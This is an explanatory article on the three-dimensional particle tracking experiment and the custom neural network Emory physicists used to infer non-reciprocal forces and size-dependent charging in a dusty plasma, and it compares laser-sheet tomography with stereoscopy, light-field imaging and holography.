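# The three-dimensional particle tracking experiment behind Emory's dusty plasma AI discovery

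## What the experiment measured and why

A dusty plasma is an ionized gas containing small solid particles, which become electrically charged. Dusty plasmas occur in Saturn's rings, in interstellar space and in the smoke of some wildfires, and physicists make them in vacuum chambers to study how particles move when each one pushes on all the others. At Emory University in Atlanta, physicists floated between 9 and 18 plastic microspheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a plasma. They swept a thin sheet of laser light through the cloud of spheres 200 times a second while one high-speed camera filmed from above, then used the images to reconstruct each sphere's path in three dimensions.

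They then trained a neural network on the paths. A neural network is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts step by step until the output fits the data. Here the output was the force per unit mass on each sphere, which the computer fitted to the spheres' actual accelerations. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) report in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* that the network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those accelerations, and that the forces it calculated contradict standard assumptions about how a particle's charge and the range of its repulsion depend on its size.

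The physicists built this small network for this one job. It learned from the recorded paths, not from text, and it is not a language model. According to Emory University's own account of the work, *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, it runs on a desktop computer. Ilya Nemenman, one of the two senior authors, explains there that little training data exists for a new problem, so the group had to design a network that could learn from a small amount. That took more than a year of weekly meetings.

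### The people and the dates

Four physicists wrote the paper. Wentao Yu, then a PhD student, and Justin Burton, whose laboratory studies dusty plasmas, did the experiments. They developed the learning method with Eslam Abdelaleem, also a graduate student at the time, and Nemenman, a theorist who works mostly on biological systems. Yu wrote all the code and Abdelaleem reviewed it.

The work is much older than the news about it. A conference abstract from March 2020, *Dynamical Inference of Forces Using Three-dimensional Tomographic Imaging of Dusty Plasmas*, described using the moving laser sheet to infer forces. Yu and Burton's *3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography*, published in *Physics of Plasmas* in June 2023, described the full tracking method. Yu and colleagues posted the first preprint of the machine-learning paper on 8 October 2023 and revised it in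 September 2024 and on 9 April 2025. PNAS published the paper on 31 July 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust*, and Emory's science blog published the university's account on 12 August.

ScienceDaily, a website that reprints university press material, republished that account on 23 April 2026, so the reports that circulated that month describe a 2025 paper rather than a new result. On 12 May 2026 the university announced, in *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), that the paper had won one of the six awards PNAS gives each year to articles it has published.

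### How a plastic sphere floats

In a plasma, some of the gas atoms have split into negatively charged electrons and positively charged ions. A solid particle in the plasma collects both. Electrons are far lighter than ions, and in Emory's chamber their temperature was 25 to 50 times higher, so at first they strike the particle much more often and it becomes negatively charged. This charge repels electrons and attracts ions, and it stops growing when the electron and ion currents to the surface cancel. For these spheres, that happens at a surplus of roughly 10,000 electrons.

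Physicists usually calculate this charge with orbital-motion-limited theory, which treats the particle as a small spherical capacitor and ignores collisions between ions and gas atoms. In this theory, all particles at the same place in a plasma settle at the same surface voltage, so their charge is proportional to their diameter. Yu (2024) warns in *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, the doctoral thesis behind the project, that the theory's approximations are typically good only to an order of magnitude, especially close to a surface, where the Emory spheres float.

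That surface is a flat metal electrode at the bottom of the chamber. It also becomes negative. The plasma sheath above it is a thin layer with few electrons and a strong electric field. The field pushes a negatively charged sphere upwards, and the sphere floats at the height where this push equals its weight. Because the field is stronger closer to the electrode, a heavier sphere floats lower.

The largest spheres used at Emory had a diameter of 12.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and the smallest 8.0. The largest are 1.6 times as wide and about four times as heavy, but if charge is proportional to diameter, they carry only 1.6 times the charge. Holding one up would therefore take a field about 2.6 times as strong, ignoring any change of charge with height.

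### Screening

Two negative spheres repel each other, but the plasma between them weakens the repulsion. Ions gather around each sphere and electrons keep away, so from a distance part of the charge is hidden. The standard formula for the force between charges q₁ and q₂ a distance r apart is

F = (q₁q₂ / 4πε₀) × (1/r) × (1/r + 1/λ) × e^(−r/λ)

where ε₀ is a constant of nature and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the force. With no screening the force would be q₁q₂/4πε₀r². At one screening length the formula leaves 74% of that, and at three screening lengths only 20%.

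In the textbook derivation, λ depends only on the temperature and density of the plasma, not on the particles. But the derivation assumes that an ion's electrical energy near a particle is much smaller than its thermal energy. Yu checked this with typical values. Half a millimetre from a particle carrying 15,000 electron charges, with a screening length of 1 mm, an ion's electrical energy is 0.026 electronvolts, the same as its thermal energy at room temperature. So the assumption fails at the distances where neighbouring spheres interact. In the sheath, the ions also move too fast to screen well, so the electrons do most of the screening. These are reasons to measure the force rather than rely on the formula.

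### Ion wakes and Newton's third law

The ions in the sheath flow down towards the electrode at more than 2 kilometres per second. A negative sphere bends their paths inwards as they pass, so they converge underneath it and form a region of excess positive charge called the ion wake. The Emory physicists compare it to the wake of a boat. Researchers commonly simplify the wake to a single positive charge at a fixed distance below each particle, as *Structure and dynamics of a glass-forming binary complex plasma with non-reciprocal interaction* (2018) does in its simulations.

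With this simplification, two particles are enough to show where ordinary intuition fails. In this example, which uses round numbers rather than measurements, one of two identical spheres is 0.3 mm higher than the other and 0.3 mm to its left. Each has a wake 0.2 mm beneath it with half the sphere's charge, and screening is left out. The direct repulsion pushes the upper sphere left and the lower sphere right with equal sideways forces, set here at 100. The upper sphere's wake is close to the lower sphere and pulls it left with a force of 121. The lower sphere's wake is far below the upper sphere and pulls it right with a force of only 19. The net sideways force is therefore 81 to the left on the upper sphere and 21 to the left on the lower one, so the upper sphere moves away and the lower one follows it.

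Physicists call such a force non-reciprocal because the push on one particle is not equal and opposite to the push on the other. Nemenman describes the same pattern in Emory's account, where a leading particle attracts the trailing one and the trailing one repels the leader. But the attraction depends on the particles' relative position. If the two spheres in the example are 1 mm apart horizontally, both are repelled, the lower one more weakly. If they float at the same height, each wake is equally far from the other sphere, and the forces are equal and opposite again.

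Newton's third law still holds here once the ions in the wake are counted. Both forces in the example point left, so the pair of spheres gains leftward momentum. But when ions pull the lower sphere to the left, the sphere pulls the ions to the right, and the stream carries their rightward momentum away. Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics where Newton's Third Law is Broken*, state that the law holds for the particles and their environment together. Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, add that, on average, such forces appear only if something drives the medium out of equilibrium. In the sheath, the steady downward flow of ions does this.

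*Investigating Solid-Fluid Phase Coexistence in DC Plasma Bilayer Crystals* (2025) attributes the melting of two-layer particle crystals partly to this effect. Physicists knew about the effect long before the Emory work, but its size was much less certain. *Ion-wake Field inside a Glass Box* (2016), an experiment with one particle above another, put the ratio between the forces the two particles exert on each other at between 5 and 60. Yu wrote in the 2024 thesis that nobody had accurately inferred the non-reciprocal force from an experiment.

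Unequal accelerations can be mistaken for non-reciprocal forces, because camera images yield acceleration, which is force divided by mass. If a large and a small Emory sphere push each other equally hard, the small one accelerates about four times as much. Fruchart and Vitelli point out that a difference in mass does not violate Newton's third law. Finding non-reciprocal forces between unequal particles therefore requires knowing, or working out, how their masses compare.

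### Why the experiment needed height

Height matters in several ways. The charge on a sphere depends on its depth in the sheath, because the surrounding ions and electrons change with depth. The effect of the wakes depends on which of two spheres is higher and by how much. Heavier spheres also sit lower.

A flat view from above does not show the spheres' heights or vertical motion. Yu and Burton give an example from a cloud of 15 spheres, in which they followed two spheres for five seconds. Seen from above, one ranged widely while the other stayed near the centre, for no visible reason. The three-dimensional paths showed that the second sphere was heavier and floated about half a millimetre lower, which explained the difference. Both spheres were also bobbing rapidly up and down. If the sideways force between two spheres changes as they bob, those changes look like random noise in a record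 without heights.

Sorting by weight also makes it hard to determine how charge depends on size. At rest, the large spheres all sit deeper in the sheath than the small ones, so a difference in charge could come from either size or depth, and more data on resting spheres cannot separate the two. Yu and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle for earlier methods. Moving spheres avoid the problem because large and small ones sometimes pass through the same height, where the forces on them can be compared.

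Height had to be measured precisely because the spheres ranged over only about 1 mm vertically, compared with about 10 mm in each horizontal direction. An error that would hardly matter horizontally could assign a sphere to the wrong part of the sheath. The vertical confinement from gravity and the electric field is about 100 times stronger than any other force on the spheres, so Yu and colleagues used height as an input and trained the network to learn only the horizontal forces.

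### Why the spheres had to move, and for a long time

A force law is a curve that gives the force at every distance. Particles that vibrate slightly about fixed positions in a regular pattern reveal only how steeply the force changes near one particular spacing. The Emory laboratory had worked this way before, in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (2022), using an earlier version of the moving laser sheet. According to the thesis, that analysis dealt with small vibrations of one or two particles and modeled force as proportional to displacement. Measuring the whole curve requires particles that repeatedly come close together and move far apart.

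The force one sphere exerts on another depends on the horizontal distance between them and on the height and size of each. A cloud of 15 spheres contains 105 pairs, and because the forces are non-reciprocal, each pair has two separate forces, 210 in all. The recording shows only how each sphere accelerates under the combined forces from its 14 neighbours, the electric and ion forces from its surroundings, and the drag of the gas. Separating these contributions requires many different arrangements of the spheres. The recording of the 15-sphere cloud lasted 49.4 seconds at 200 laser sweeps per second, which gave nearly 10,000 arrangements.

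The software also had to track each sphere individually throughout the recording. Common imaging methods average the motion of neighbouring particles into a map of velocities, which is adequate for studying a flow but useless here, because each sphere has its own mass and charge. Yu and colleagues could not weigh the floating spheres, so they used each sphere's average height over the entire recording as a stand-in for mass, because heavier spheres float lower. If the software mixed up two spheres halfway through, each recorded path would combine parts of both spheres' paths, and its average height would not be a reliable guide to either sphere's mass.

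## Preparing the plasma and the particles

The experiment takes place in a GEC reference cell, a standard type of stainless-steel vacuum chamber. It is filled with argon at about 1 pascal (Pa), roughly a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Yu and colleagues made their five recordings at pressures between 0.75 and 1.20 Pa.

The electrode is a flat aluminium disk, 15 cm across, near the bottom of the chamber. A power supply drives it with 2 to 7 watts at 13.56 megahertz. The alternating voltage accelerates free electrons, which knock more electrons out of the argon atoms. Electrons, unlike the heavier ions, can follow the rapidly changing voltage, so the disk collects electrons until it settles at a steady negative voltage, between −15 and −5 volts relative to the chamber wall.

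An aluminium ring, 3.7 mm high according to Yu, runs round the edge of the disk. Its electric field pushes the negative spheres back towards the middle, which keeps them from sliding off. In experiments with single spheres, Yu found that this confinement could be 1.5 times as stiff in one direction as in the other, although the apparatus was close to symmetric. Yu suspected that background flows in the plasma were the cause. A model of the experiment therefore cannot assume that the confinement is equally stiff in both directions.

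A small reservoir on an arm that passes through the chamber wall holds the spheres above the electrode. The experimenter shakes the arm, and a few spheres fall out, charge up in the plasma and float about 4.2 mm above the disk. The experimenter may then have to remove some to get the right number. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles* (Méndez Harper, Gogia and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Emory laboratory isolated a single sphere by pulsing the power, so that some spheres fell each time the plasma went out. The paper cautions that the spheres left floating may be the smaller ones.

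### Measuring the plasma

The density and electron temperature come from a Langmuir probe, a thin wire that collects current from the plasma while the experimenter varies the wire's voltage. Méndez Harper and colleagues built theirs from tungsten wire 0.1 mm thick, with 5 mm exposed, and swept its voltage from −100 to +100 volts.

When the wire is strongly negative, it repels electrons and collects only ions. As its voltage rises, more electrons arrive, and at the floating voltage the two currents cancel. The electron current then grows exponentially until the wire reaches the voltage of the plasma, and more slowly after that. The change of slope marks the plasma voltage. In argon, the gap between the floating voltage and the plasma voltage is about five times the electron temperature in electronvolts. With the electrode at −6 V, the floating voltage was about 15.5 V and the plasma voltage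 about 22 V, which gives an electron temperature of 1.3 electronvolts, or 15,000 kelvin. The plasma voltage was uncertain by 1 to 2 V, so the temperature is uncertain by 0.2 to 0.4 electronvolts.

The density follows from the ion current at the floating voltage, which the physicists found by extending the straight, ion-only part of the curve. They then solved

I = ½ n e A √(kTₑ/mᵢ)

for the density n, where e is the charge of one electron, A the exposed area of the wire, k Boltzmann's constant, Tₑ the electron temperature and mᵢ the mass of an argon ion. At about 1 Pa the result rose from 2.2 × 10¹³ ions per cubic metre with the electrode at −6 V to 5.6 × 10¹³ at −40 V. Yu and colleagues give 2 to 6 × 10¹³ for their own plasma, with electrons at 1 to 2 electronvolts and ions and gas atoms at 0.04. At 1 Pa and room temperature, that density means one ion for every 4 to 12 million argon atoms.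 Density and temperature together also fix how well electrons alone would screen a charge: Méndez Harper and colleagues calculated a screening length of 1.2 to 1.8 mm.

The plasma's voltage oscillates at 13.56 megahertz, which would smear the curve. To prevent this, the probe contains two resonant circuits that block currents at that frequency and at twice that frequency, and a larger auxiliary electrode that makes the wire's voltage follow the plasma's.

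These figures describe the plasma above the sheath, not where the spheres float. The wire was 40 mm above the electrode, and the chamber contained no particles. The later experiment added a magnet, which Méndez Harper and colleagues do not mention. They also doubted that probe measurements in the sheath would be reliable enough to determine a sphere's charge, because the probe disturbs the sheath.

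### Choosing the spheres

The spheres are melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic with a density of 1,510 kilograms per cubic metre. The manufacturer, microParticles GmbH, sells them by diameter. Yu and colleagues used three sizes:

| Labelled diameter (micrometres) | Mass (nanograms) |
|---|---|
| 12.8 ± 0.32 | 1.65 ± 0.12 |
| 9.46 ± 0.10 | 0.66 ± 0.02 |
| 8.00 ± 0.09 | 0.40 ± 0.01 |

The researchers deliberately used particles of different sizes. Most dusty plasma experiments aim for identical particles, which simplifies the analysis but leaves no way to measure how charge depends on size. Identical spheres would also float at nearly the same height, where non-reciprocal forces are barely noticeable.

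Spheres with the same label also differ from one another, so the label is a poor guide to a sphere's actual mass. For the largest ones, the stated spread of 2.5% in diameter means a spread of about 7% in mass. The stated spread may also understate the variation. Méndez Harper and colleagues measured more than 1,000 particles under a microscope, and their typical distribution for spheres labelled 9.46 µm had a mean of 9.83 µm. Blurred edges explain most of that difference, since they make a sphere look 2 to 3% too large. But the distribution also had a second peak at larger sizes, which the manufacturer had not reported. This peak is consistent with the laboratory's earlier observation of a few spheres floating slightly below the main layer in the plasma. Particles can also shrink in a plasma.

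### What holds a sphere up

A floating sphere is in balance when the electric force equals its weight, qE = mg. For a 9.46 µm sphere, the weight is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If it carries 10,000 surplus electrons, the field must be

E = mg/q = (6.6 × 10⁻¹³ kg × 9.8 m/s²) / (10⁴ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ C) ≈ 4,000 volts per metre.

A rough check using the voltages suggests that a field of 4,000 volts per metre is plausible. The plasma is about 22 V above the chamber wall, and the electrode is 5 to 15 V below it. If that difference falls across a sheath 4 to 5 mm thick, the average field is 5,000 to 9,000 volts per metre. The field is weaker than average near the top of the sheath, where the spheres float.

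The figure of 10,000 electrons is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and so is any field derived from it. The force balance fixes only the product of charge and field, so a sphere with twice the charge would float in half the field. Estimates of the charge differ widely. Yu used orbital-motion-limited theory to calculate 16,600 to 19,200 electrons for a 9.46 µm sphere, which would need a field of only 2,100 to 2,400 volts per metre. Yu and Burton give a range of 10,000 to 50,000 for their spheres. Méndez Harper and colleagues followed one sphere as it moved up and down through the sheath, worked out the electric force at each height, and divided it by a calculated field. They obtained about 10,000 electrons at the edge of the sheath and 60,000 to 70,000 in the middle, but the accuracy of those numbers depends on the model of the field.

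The streaming ions also push the sphere downwards, transferring momentum when they hit it or when its charge deflects them as they pass. Méndez Harper and colleagues put this force, called ion drag, at no more than 9% of the sphere's weight, so leaving it out makes little difference to an estimate this rough.

### Stirring the cloud with a magnet

Ion drag matters much more horizontally, where gravity does not act. Yu and colleagues placed a cylindrical neodymium magnet 7.5 cm in diameter inside the electrode. Its field at the height of the spheres is about 0.04 tesla, some 800 times the Earth's.

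The magnet moves the spheres mostly indirectly, by deflecting the stream of ions, which carries the spheres around. In Yu and Burton's cloud, 15 spheres circled about twice a second at radii of around 3 mm, or about 40 mm per second. At that speed, the direct magnetic force on a sphere with 10,000 surplus electrons is more than 10,000 times weaker than the drag of the gas.

A magnetic field pushes a moving charge at right angles to both its motion and the field. The field would not push an ion falling straight down a vertical field line. But the ions also have some horizontal velocity, as Yu and Burton point out, and the field of a disk-shaped magnet spreads outwards from its centre. Both effects push the ions around the central axis, so they swirl as they fall.

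The ions swirl only slightly, because an argon ion moving at 2 kilometres per second across a field of 0.04 tesla would follow a circle 2 cm in radius, but at 1 Pa it travels only about 4 mm before it collides with a gas atom. This slight swirl is enough to move the particles, since a sideways force of only about 0.5% of its weight keeps a 9.46 µm sphere circling at 40 mm per second against drag from the gas.

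The magnet affects electrons far more. At the temperatures in this plasma, they circle within about a tenth of a millimetre, so the magnet could change how they reach a sphere and how they screen it. Yu suggests in the thesis that even a weak magnetic field may contribute to the unexpected screening found using the network.

Stirring widens the range of distances and heights in the data because lighter spheres swing out further than heavier ones. The network can give a force only for the kinds of arrangement that occur in the recording.

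### Drag from the gas

The gas constantly slows the spheres. At 1 Pa, an argon atom travels several millimetres between collisions, hundreds of times the width of a sphere. The gas therefore does not flow round a sphere as air flows round a ball. Atoms strike it one at a time, and when it moves, more of them hit the front than the back. Epstein's law describes the resulting deceleration, which is γ times the velocity:

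γ = δ × (2P / aρ) × √(2m / πkT)

P is the gas pressure, a the sphere's radius, ρ its density, m the mass of a gas atom and T the gas temperature. The factor δ lies between 1.0 and 1.44, depending on how atoms bounce off the surface. Méndez Harper and colleagues used 1.44, which a recent experiment had measured to within 0.05. (*Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* prints the formula without the first 2, but its numerical values include it.)

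For these spheres in argon, the law becomes γ = 12.2 P/d per second, with P in pascals and the diameter d in micrometres. A 9.46 µm sphere at 1 Pa has γ = 12.2/9.46 = 1.29 per second, and would lose 63% of its speed in 0.78 seconds if it were coasting. Without a steady supply of energy, the spheres would be at rest for almost all of a 49-second recording. The swirling ions supply much of that energy, and the non-reciprocal forces between the spheres can add more.

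A larger sphere has more surface for atoms to hit, but its mass increases even more, so it loses speed more slowly. For a 12.8 µm sphere at the same pressure, γ is 0.95 per second. Because γ depends on diameter, the physicists later use it as an independent check on each sphere's mass.

### Too few spheres

Stirring does not work on a small cloud. Yu and colleagues often saw clouds of fewer than about nine spheres settle into a crystal, a regular pattern that rotated as a whole and was easy to recognize on film. The distances between the spheres in such a crystal hardly change, so a longer recording adds little information about how the force varies with distance.

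Nine spheres is too close to the borderline to be a safe minimum. The supplementary films show rotating crystals of six and nine spheres, but one of the five recordings used for training also has nine.

### Too little gas

Below a threshold pressure, typically about 1 Pa, spheres start to bob up and down on their own. The threshold depends on the size of the sphere and the voltage of the electrode. Méndez Harper and colleagues found that lowering the pressure by a few tenths of a pascal could take a sphere from rest to an oscillation of 10 mm. The motion stayed regular for minutes, at about 7 cycles per second in one recording. The largest oscillations carried the sphere out of the sheath, so it spent part of every cycle in free fall.

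They explain this by the time a sphere's charge takes to adjust to its surroundings. The sphere collects more electrons deeper in the sheath, so with this delay its charge is a little too small on the way down and a little too large on the way up. The upward electric force is therefore stronger while the sphere rises than while it falls, and the sphere gains energy in every cycle. At higher pressure the gas removes that energy as fast as the sphere gains it, but at low pressure the gas removes it more slowly and the oscillation grows.

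Yu and Burton used the effect to keep a cloud of 11 spheres moving at 0.1 Pa, with vertical swings of about 1 mm. For learning forces between spheres, the magnet has the advantage of driving mostly horizontal motion. Vertical motion is largest in the recording at 0.75 Pa, the lowest pressure of the five, but even there its standard deviation is only 0.12 mm.

### Drifting conditions

The network assumes that the same forces act throughout a recording. The plasma was steady on short timescales. With the probe near the edge of the sheath, Méndez Harper and colleagues found no fluctuations between 0.1 and 1,000 cycles per second that could have set off the oscillations. Slow changes are harder to avoid, and *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* reports drift in nearly all its experiments, most visibly in the resting position of a sphere. The shift was less than one camera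 pixel, or about 50 micrometres. That was a serious problem in a study of tiny vibrations, but it matters much less when spheres travel several millimetres.

A change in the plasma could still alter the forces themselves. If the pressure falls, for example, the sheath expands and the spheres rise. Yu and colleagues looked for such changes by training the network on nine-tenths of a recording and testing it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The forces learned from one part of the recording also held in the others, which they would not have done if the plasma had drifted much.

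In some of the single-sphere experiments, the sphere's random motion grew stronger over time, and Yu suspected that extra dust too small for the camera to detect was the cause. The remedy was often to switch off the plasma, let the sphere drop and start again with a new one.

### Which settings belong to which experiment

The Emory laboratory has used much the same apparatus for several studies, and their settings are easy to confuse.

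| Work | Spheres | Pressure | Power or electrode voltage | Height above electrode | Magnetic field for stirring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Méndez Harper and colleagues | One, oscillating | 0.6–1.3 Pa | −6 to −40 V | 14 mm in one example at 0.61 Pa | None |
| *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* | One or two, nearly still | 0.6–1.3 Pa | 2.9 W, −36.3 V | Varies with pressure | None |
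| Yu and Burton | 11 | 0.1 Pa | 0.3–5 W | 1–2 cm | None |
| Yu and Burton | 15 | 1.0 Pa | 0.3–5 W | 1–2 cm | 0.05 T |
| Yu and colleagues | 9 to 18, in five recordings | 0.75–1.20 Pa | 2–7 W, −15 to −5 V | 4.2 mm | 0.04 T |

Yu and Burton filmed their cloud of 15 spheres at 1.0 Pa, while Yu and colleagues used a different recording of 15 spheres, made at 0.75 Pa, for training. For the five training recordings, Yu's 2024 thesis gives a height of about 5 mm and the 2025 text gives 4.2 mm. An older version of the preprint, titled *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, omits the height, power and electrode voltage and refers readers to earlier papers, whose settings differ.

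The reported heights and magnetic fields are hard to reconcile. Yu and Burton give a height of 1 to 2 cm for both their experiments, and a field of 0.05 tesla where the spheres floated. In the 2025 text, the spheres float much closer to the electrode but in a weaker field, even though the field above a magnet normally weakens with distance. Either the laboratory changed the arrangement between the two studies or some of these approximate figures are wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to measure both the height and the field.

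## Choosing a way to see particles in three dimensions

The experiment had to track 10 to 20 fast-moving spheres in a space of about 10 × 10 × 1 mm, without confusing one sphere with another, through thousands of volumes. A volume is one complete three-dimensional snapshot of the cloud.

Tracking software links a sphere in one volume to a nearby sphere in the next. This is reliable only if the spheres move much less between volumes than the spacing between neighboring spheres. Fifteen spheres spread evenly over a disk 10 mm across would be a little over 2 mm apart. At 40 mm per second, a sphere moves 0.2 mm in a two-hundredth of a second, so the correct link is obvious. In a tenth of a second it moves 4 mm, and the nearest sphere in the next volume may well be a different one.

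Yu and Burton also measured the spheres bobbing up and down at up to 25 cycles per second. A system that takes fewer than 50 volumes per second cannot record such an oscillation correctly, and calculating accelerations requires several volumes per cycle.

The experiment had to measure heights to well under half a millimetre, because the two spheres whose horizontal paths made no sense from above differed in height by only half a millimetre. Higher spheres in the same cloud also bobbed up and down faster.

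### One camera and a flat view

Researchers usually film a dusty plasma by fanning a laser beam into a flat sheet that lights up one layer of particles, then pointing a camera at that layer. The camera needs little calibration beyond the pixel size and can follow a particle for as long as it stays in the sheet, but it doesn't record depth.

Physicists still work this way. The 2025 paper *Structural States of Filamentary Microgravity Dusty Plasma* describes experiments in PK-4, a dusty plasma chamber on the International Space Station, with one laser sheet and two cameras recording at 71.4 frames per second. The second camera widened the view to about 44 × 7 mm but did not add depth.

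Neural networks can help find the particles in such images. Dormagen, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net*, trained networks on artificial images of 40 to 350 particles because labelling real images was impractical. The networks locate each particle within the image, so the positions are still two-dimensional.

### Several cameras

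Stereoscopy finds depth much as a pair of eyes does. Two or more synchronized cameras film the same space from different directions, and the point where their lines of sight to a particle cross gives its position. In *Stereoscopic imaging of dusty plasmas* (2016), Melzer, Himpel and colleagues describe the systems they built at the University of Greifswald, which record about 200 frames per second on aircraft and 500 in the laboratory. They put the error in a particle's position at around 10 micrometres, which would have been easily small enough for Emory's experiment.

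Calibrating the cameras takes some work. The Greifswald physicists hold up a plate printed with dots 1 mm apart, turn and shift it, and take 30 to 40 pictures with each camera. They must repeat this whenever someone adjusts a mirror or the focus. On parabolic flights, which provide about 22 seconds of weightlessness at a time, they calibrate before and after each day's flying.

Matching the images is harder, because every particle looks like the same small bright patch. A particle seen by one camera could lie anywhere along a line of sight, which appears as a line in the second camera's image. Any particle within about a pixel of that line could be the match. A third camera often identifies the right one. With only two cameras, the software follows every candidate for 50 frames or more and keeps the one that stays close to the line throughout. This gives reliable matches but discards correct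 ones whenever the track in either camera breaks off. Melzer and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 visible particles for a megapixel camera.

In denser clouds, particles hide one another and there are more possible matches. In *Three-dimensional single particle tracking in dense dust clouds*, Himpel, Killer and colleagues (2012) avoided this by mixing in fluorescent particles and tracking only those. Melzer and colleagues give an example from a 2013 flight, in which 1 to 2% of the particles were fluorescent. Each camera captured about 50 of them, in a cloud with roughly 40,000 particles per cubic centimetre. A recording of 1,500 frames, or 8.3 seconds, yielded 233 tracks at least 75 frames long.

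Yu and Burton give a lower track length for stereoscopy in dense dusty plasmas, 30 to 50 frames in a volume of 10 to 100 cubic millimetres, although in their conclusion they give about 100 frames. Even a track of 100 frames lasts only about half a second at the speed of the Greifswald flight cameras.

But these figures come from dense clouds, so they are a poor guide to what stereoscopy could do with 15 spheres. Fifteen is far below the limit of 200, and the Greifswald cameras were fast enough. Outside plasma physics, *3D tracking of Plankton with single-camera stereoscopy* (2025) describes following individual organisms for several minutes with one camera and two mirrors. Stereoscopy could probably have produced long tracks at Emory too. By using one camera, Yu and Burton avoided having to calibrate several and match their images.

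The shape of the cloud also favours a view from above. Seen from the side, all 15 spheres lie within a strip 10 mm wide and 1 mm tall. If they are spread evenly and each appears as a spot 0.1 mm wide, a side image contains 0.4 overlapping pairs on average, compared with 0.04 from above. Extra cameras would resolve many of these overlaps but would need more calibration.

Short tracks can be enough to measure some forces. Buttenschön, Himpel and Melzer worked out the force field in the void, an empty region in the middle of a dust cloud, from more than 500 tracks of particles shot into it (*Spatially resolved three-dimensional particle dynamics in the void of dusty plasmas*, 2011). Pooling tracks like this works if the particles all respond alike. The Emory model treats each particle individually, with its own size (Yu, Nemenman and colleagues, *Using machine learning to turn particles into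 probes in dusty plasmas*).

### Better software for several cameras

Newer programs go beyond matching bright spots between cameras. Some divide the space into small cells and calculate how likely each cell is to contain a particle, given the brightness at the corresponding point in every image. Shake-the-Box, an algorithm published in 2016 for studying fluid flows, extends each track to predict where the particle will be next, then adjusts the prediction until it fits the images. Other researchers simulate the images that several cameras would take of particles at known positions, then train a neural network to recover the positions from the images. Yu and Burton had the statistical and neural-network methods in mind when they gave the figure of 30 to 50 frames in 2023.

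The Greifswald group has since added a fourth camera. In *Three-dimensional investigation of dust flows around obstacles under microgravity* (2024), Schütt, Knapek and colleagues reported using four cameras to film dust streaming past a tungsten wire. A 2025 paper by the same physicists, summarized in the American Institute of Physics' news pages, is about the shock waves that form in front of the wire. Shock waves are properties of the whole flow, and studying them does not require following one particle for a minute.

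In their review *DustNET*, Wang, Burton and colleagues (2026), including Nemenman and Melzer, write that dusty plasma researchers have yet to adopt many of the latest machine-learning methods. They note that labeling millions of images by hand would be laborious, and propose a shared collection of real and simulated data for training networks.

### Depth from a single exposure

A light-field camera has an array of tiny lenses in front of its sensor. Each lens sends light arriving from different directions to different pixels, so a computer can refocus the picture after the exposure. *Single exposure 3D imaging of dusty plasma clusters* (Hartmann, Donkó and Donkó, 2013) describes a test of this method with a cheap consumer camera on about 60 spheres floating in a single layer 14 mm across. From one exposure, the researchers computed 40 pictures focused at different distances. They took each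 sphere's depth to be the distance at which it looked brightest.

The error in depth was about 7% of the spacing between spheres, or roughly 0.1 mm for a layer of that size, which was four times the error in the other two directions. Such an error might have been tolerable at Emory, but the test used a single picture from a still camera, so it did not show whether the method could track moving spheres. Industrial light-field cameras that could film at up to 180 frames per second already existed.

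Digital holography uses no lenses. A wide laser beam shines through the cloud onto a sensor, and the light each particle scatters interferes with the rest of the beam to form rings. The centre of the rings gives the particle's position across the beam, and their spacing gives its depth. The rings are faint against the direct beam, so the sensor must be large and very sensitive to small differences in brightness. The method also takes a lot of computation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, as of 2013 physicists had used it only on motionless clusters of a few large particles. Its use elsewhere has grown since. Mehmood, Muller and colleagues (2025) report in *Three-dimensional tracking of microswimmer suspensions* that holographic tracking still has trouble reaching high resolution when there are many particles, and they built a system with several cameras instead.

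Hartmann and colleagues also describe lighting the cloud with two colours, one fading with depth as the other brightens. Two cameras with colour filters view the cloud from the same direction, and the ratio of the two colours' brightness gives each particle's depth. But the brightness of laser light scattered by a small sphere depends strongly on the scattering angle, which can distort the ratio.

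### Moving a sheet of light through the cloud

Yu and Burton chose the remaining option, laser-sheet tomography, in which the laser sheet moves through the cloud and a camera photographs it slice by slice. A sphere lights up only when the sheet reaches it, so the slice in which it appears gives its height. This method doesn't require matching views from different cameras.

Sheet scanning was slow for many years. *Density distribution of a dust cloud in three-dimensional complex plasmas*, a 2016 paper, describes a platform that moved the sheet at 0.6 mm per second while a camera took 50 frames per second. The slices were only 12 micrometres apart, but crossing a cloud 1 mm deep at that speed takes 1.7 seconds, long enough for a sphere in Emory's stirred cloud to circle about three times. According to Yu and Burton, most sheet scanning in dusty plasmas captured about one volume per second or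 less, and the fastest earlier work captured 15.

In *High speed laser tomography system* (2008), Samsonov, Elsaesser and colleagues had already replaced the moving platform with a pair of small rotating mirrors. Their system reached 120,000 slices per second, but its longest sequences were 24 volumes of up to 256 slices each, which would last about a twentieth of a second at top speed.

At up to 2,000 slices per second, the sheet stayed within 0.1 mm of its intended position. At higher speeds, the mirrors' inertia made them lag and sweep a shorter distance. This happened the same way each time, so the physicists could correct for it.

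Their test in a real plasma was much slower, recording 7.8 volumes per second for about one second (eight volumes). It showed an almost motionless layer of small spheres with a few larger ones moving beneath it at up to 16 mm per second, or 2 mm between volumes. At Emory's 40 mm per second, a sphere would have moved 5 mm between volumes, about twice the distance to its neighbours.

The camera's frame rate equals the number of volumes scanned per second multiplied by the number of slices in each, so scanning faster requires either a faster camera or fewer slices, and Emory used both.

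| Experiment | Particles | Camera frames per second | Slices per volume | Volumes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsonov and colleagues, plasma test | One layer and a few larger spheres | 1,000 | 128 | 7.8 |
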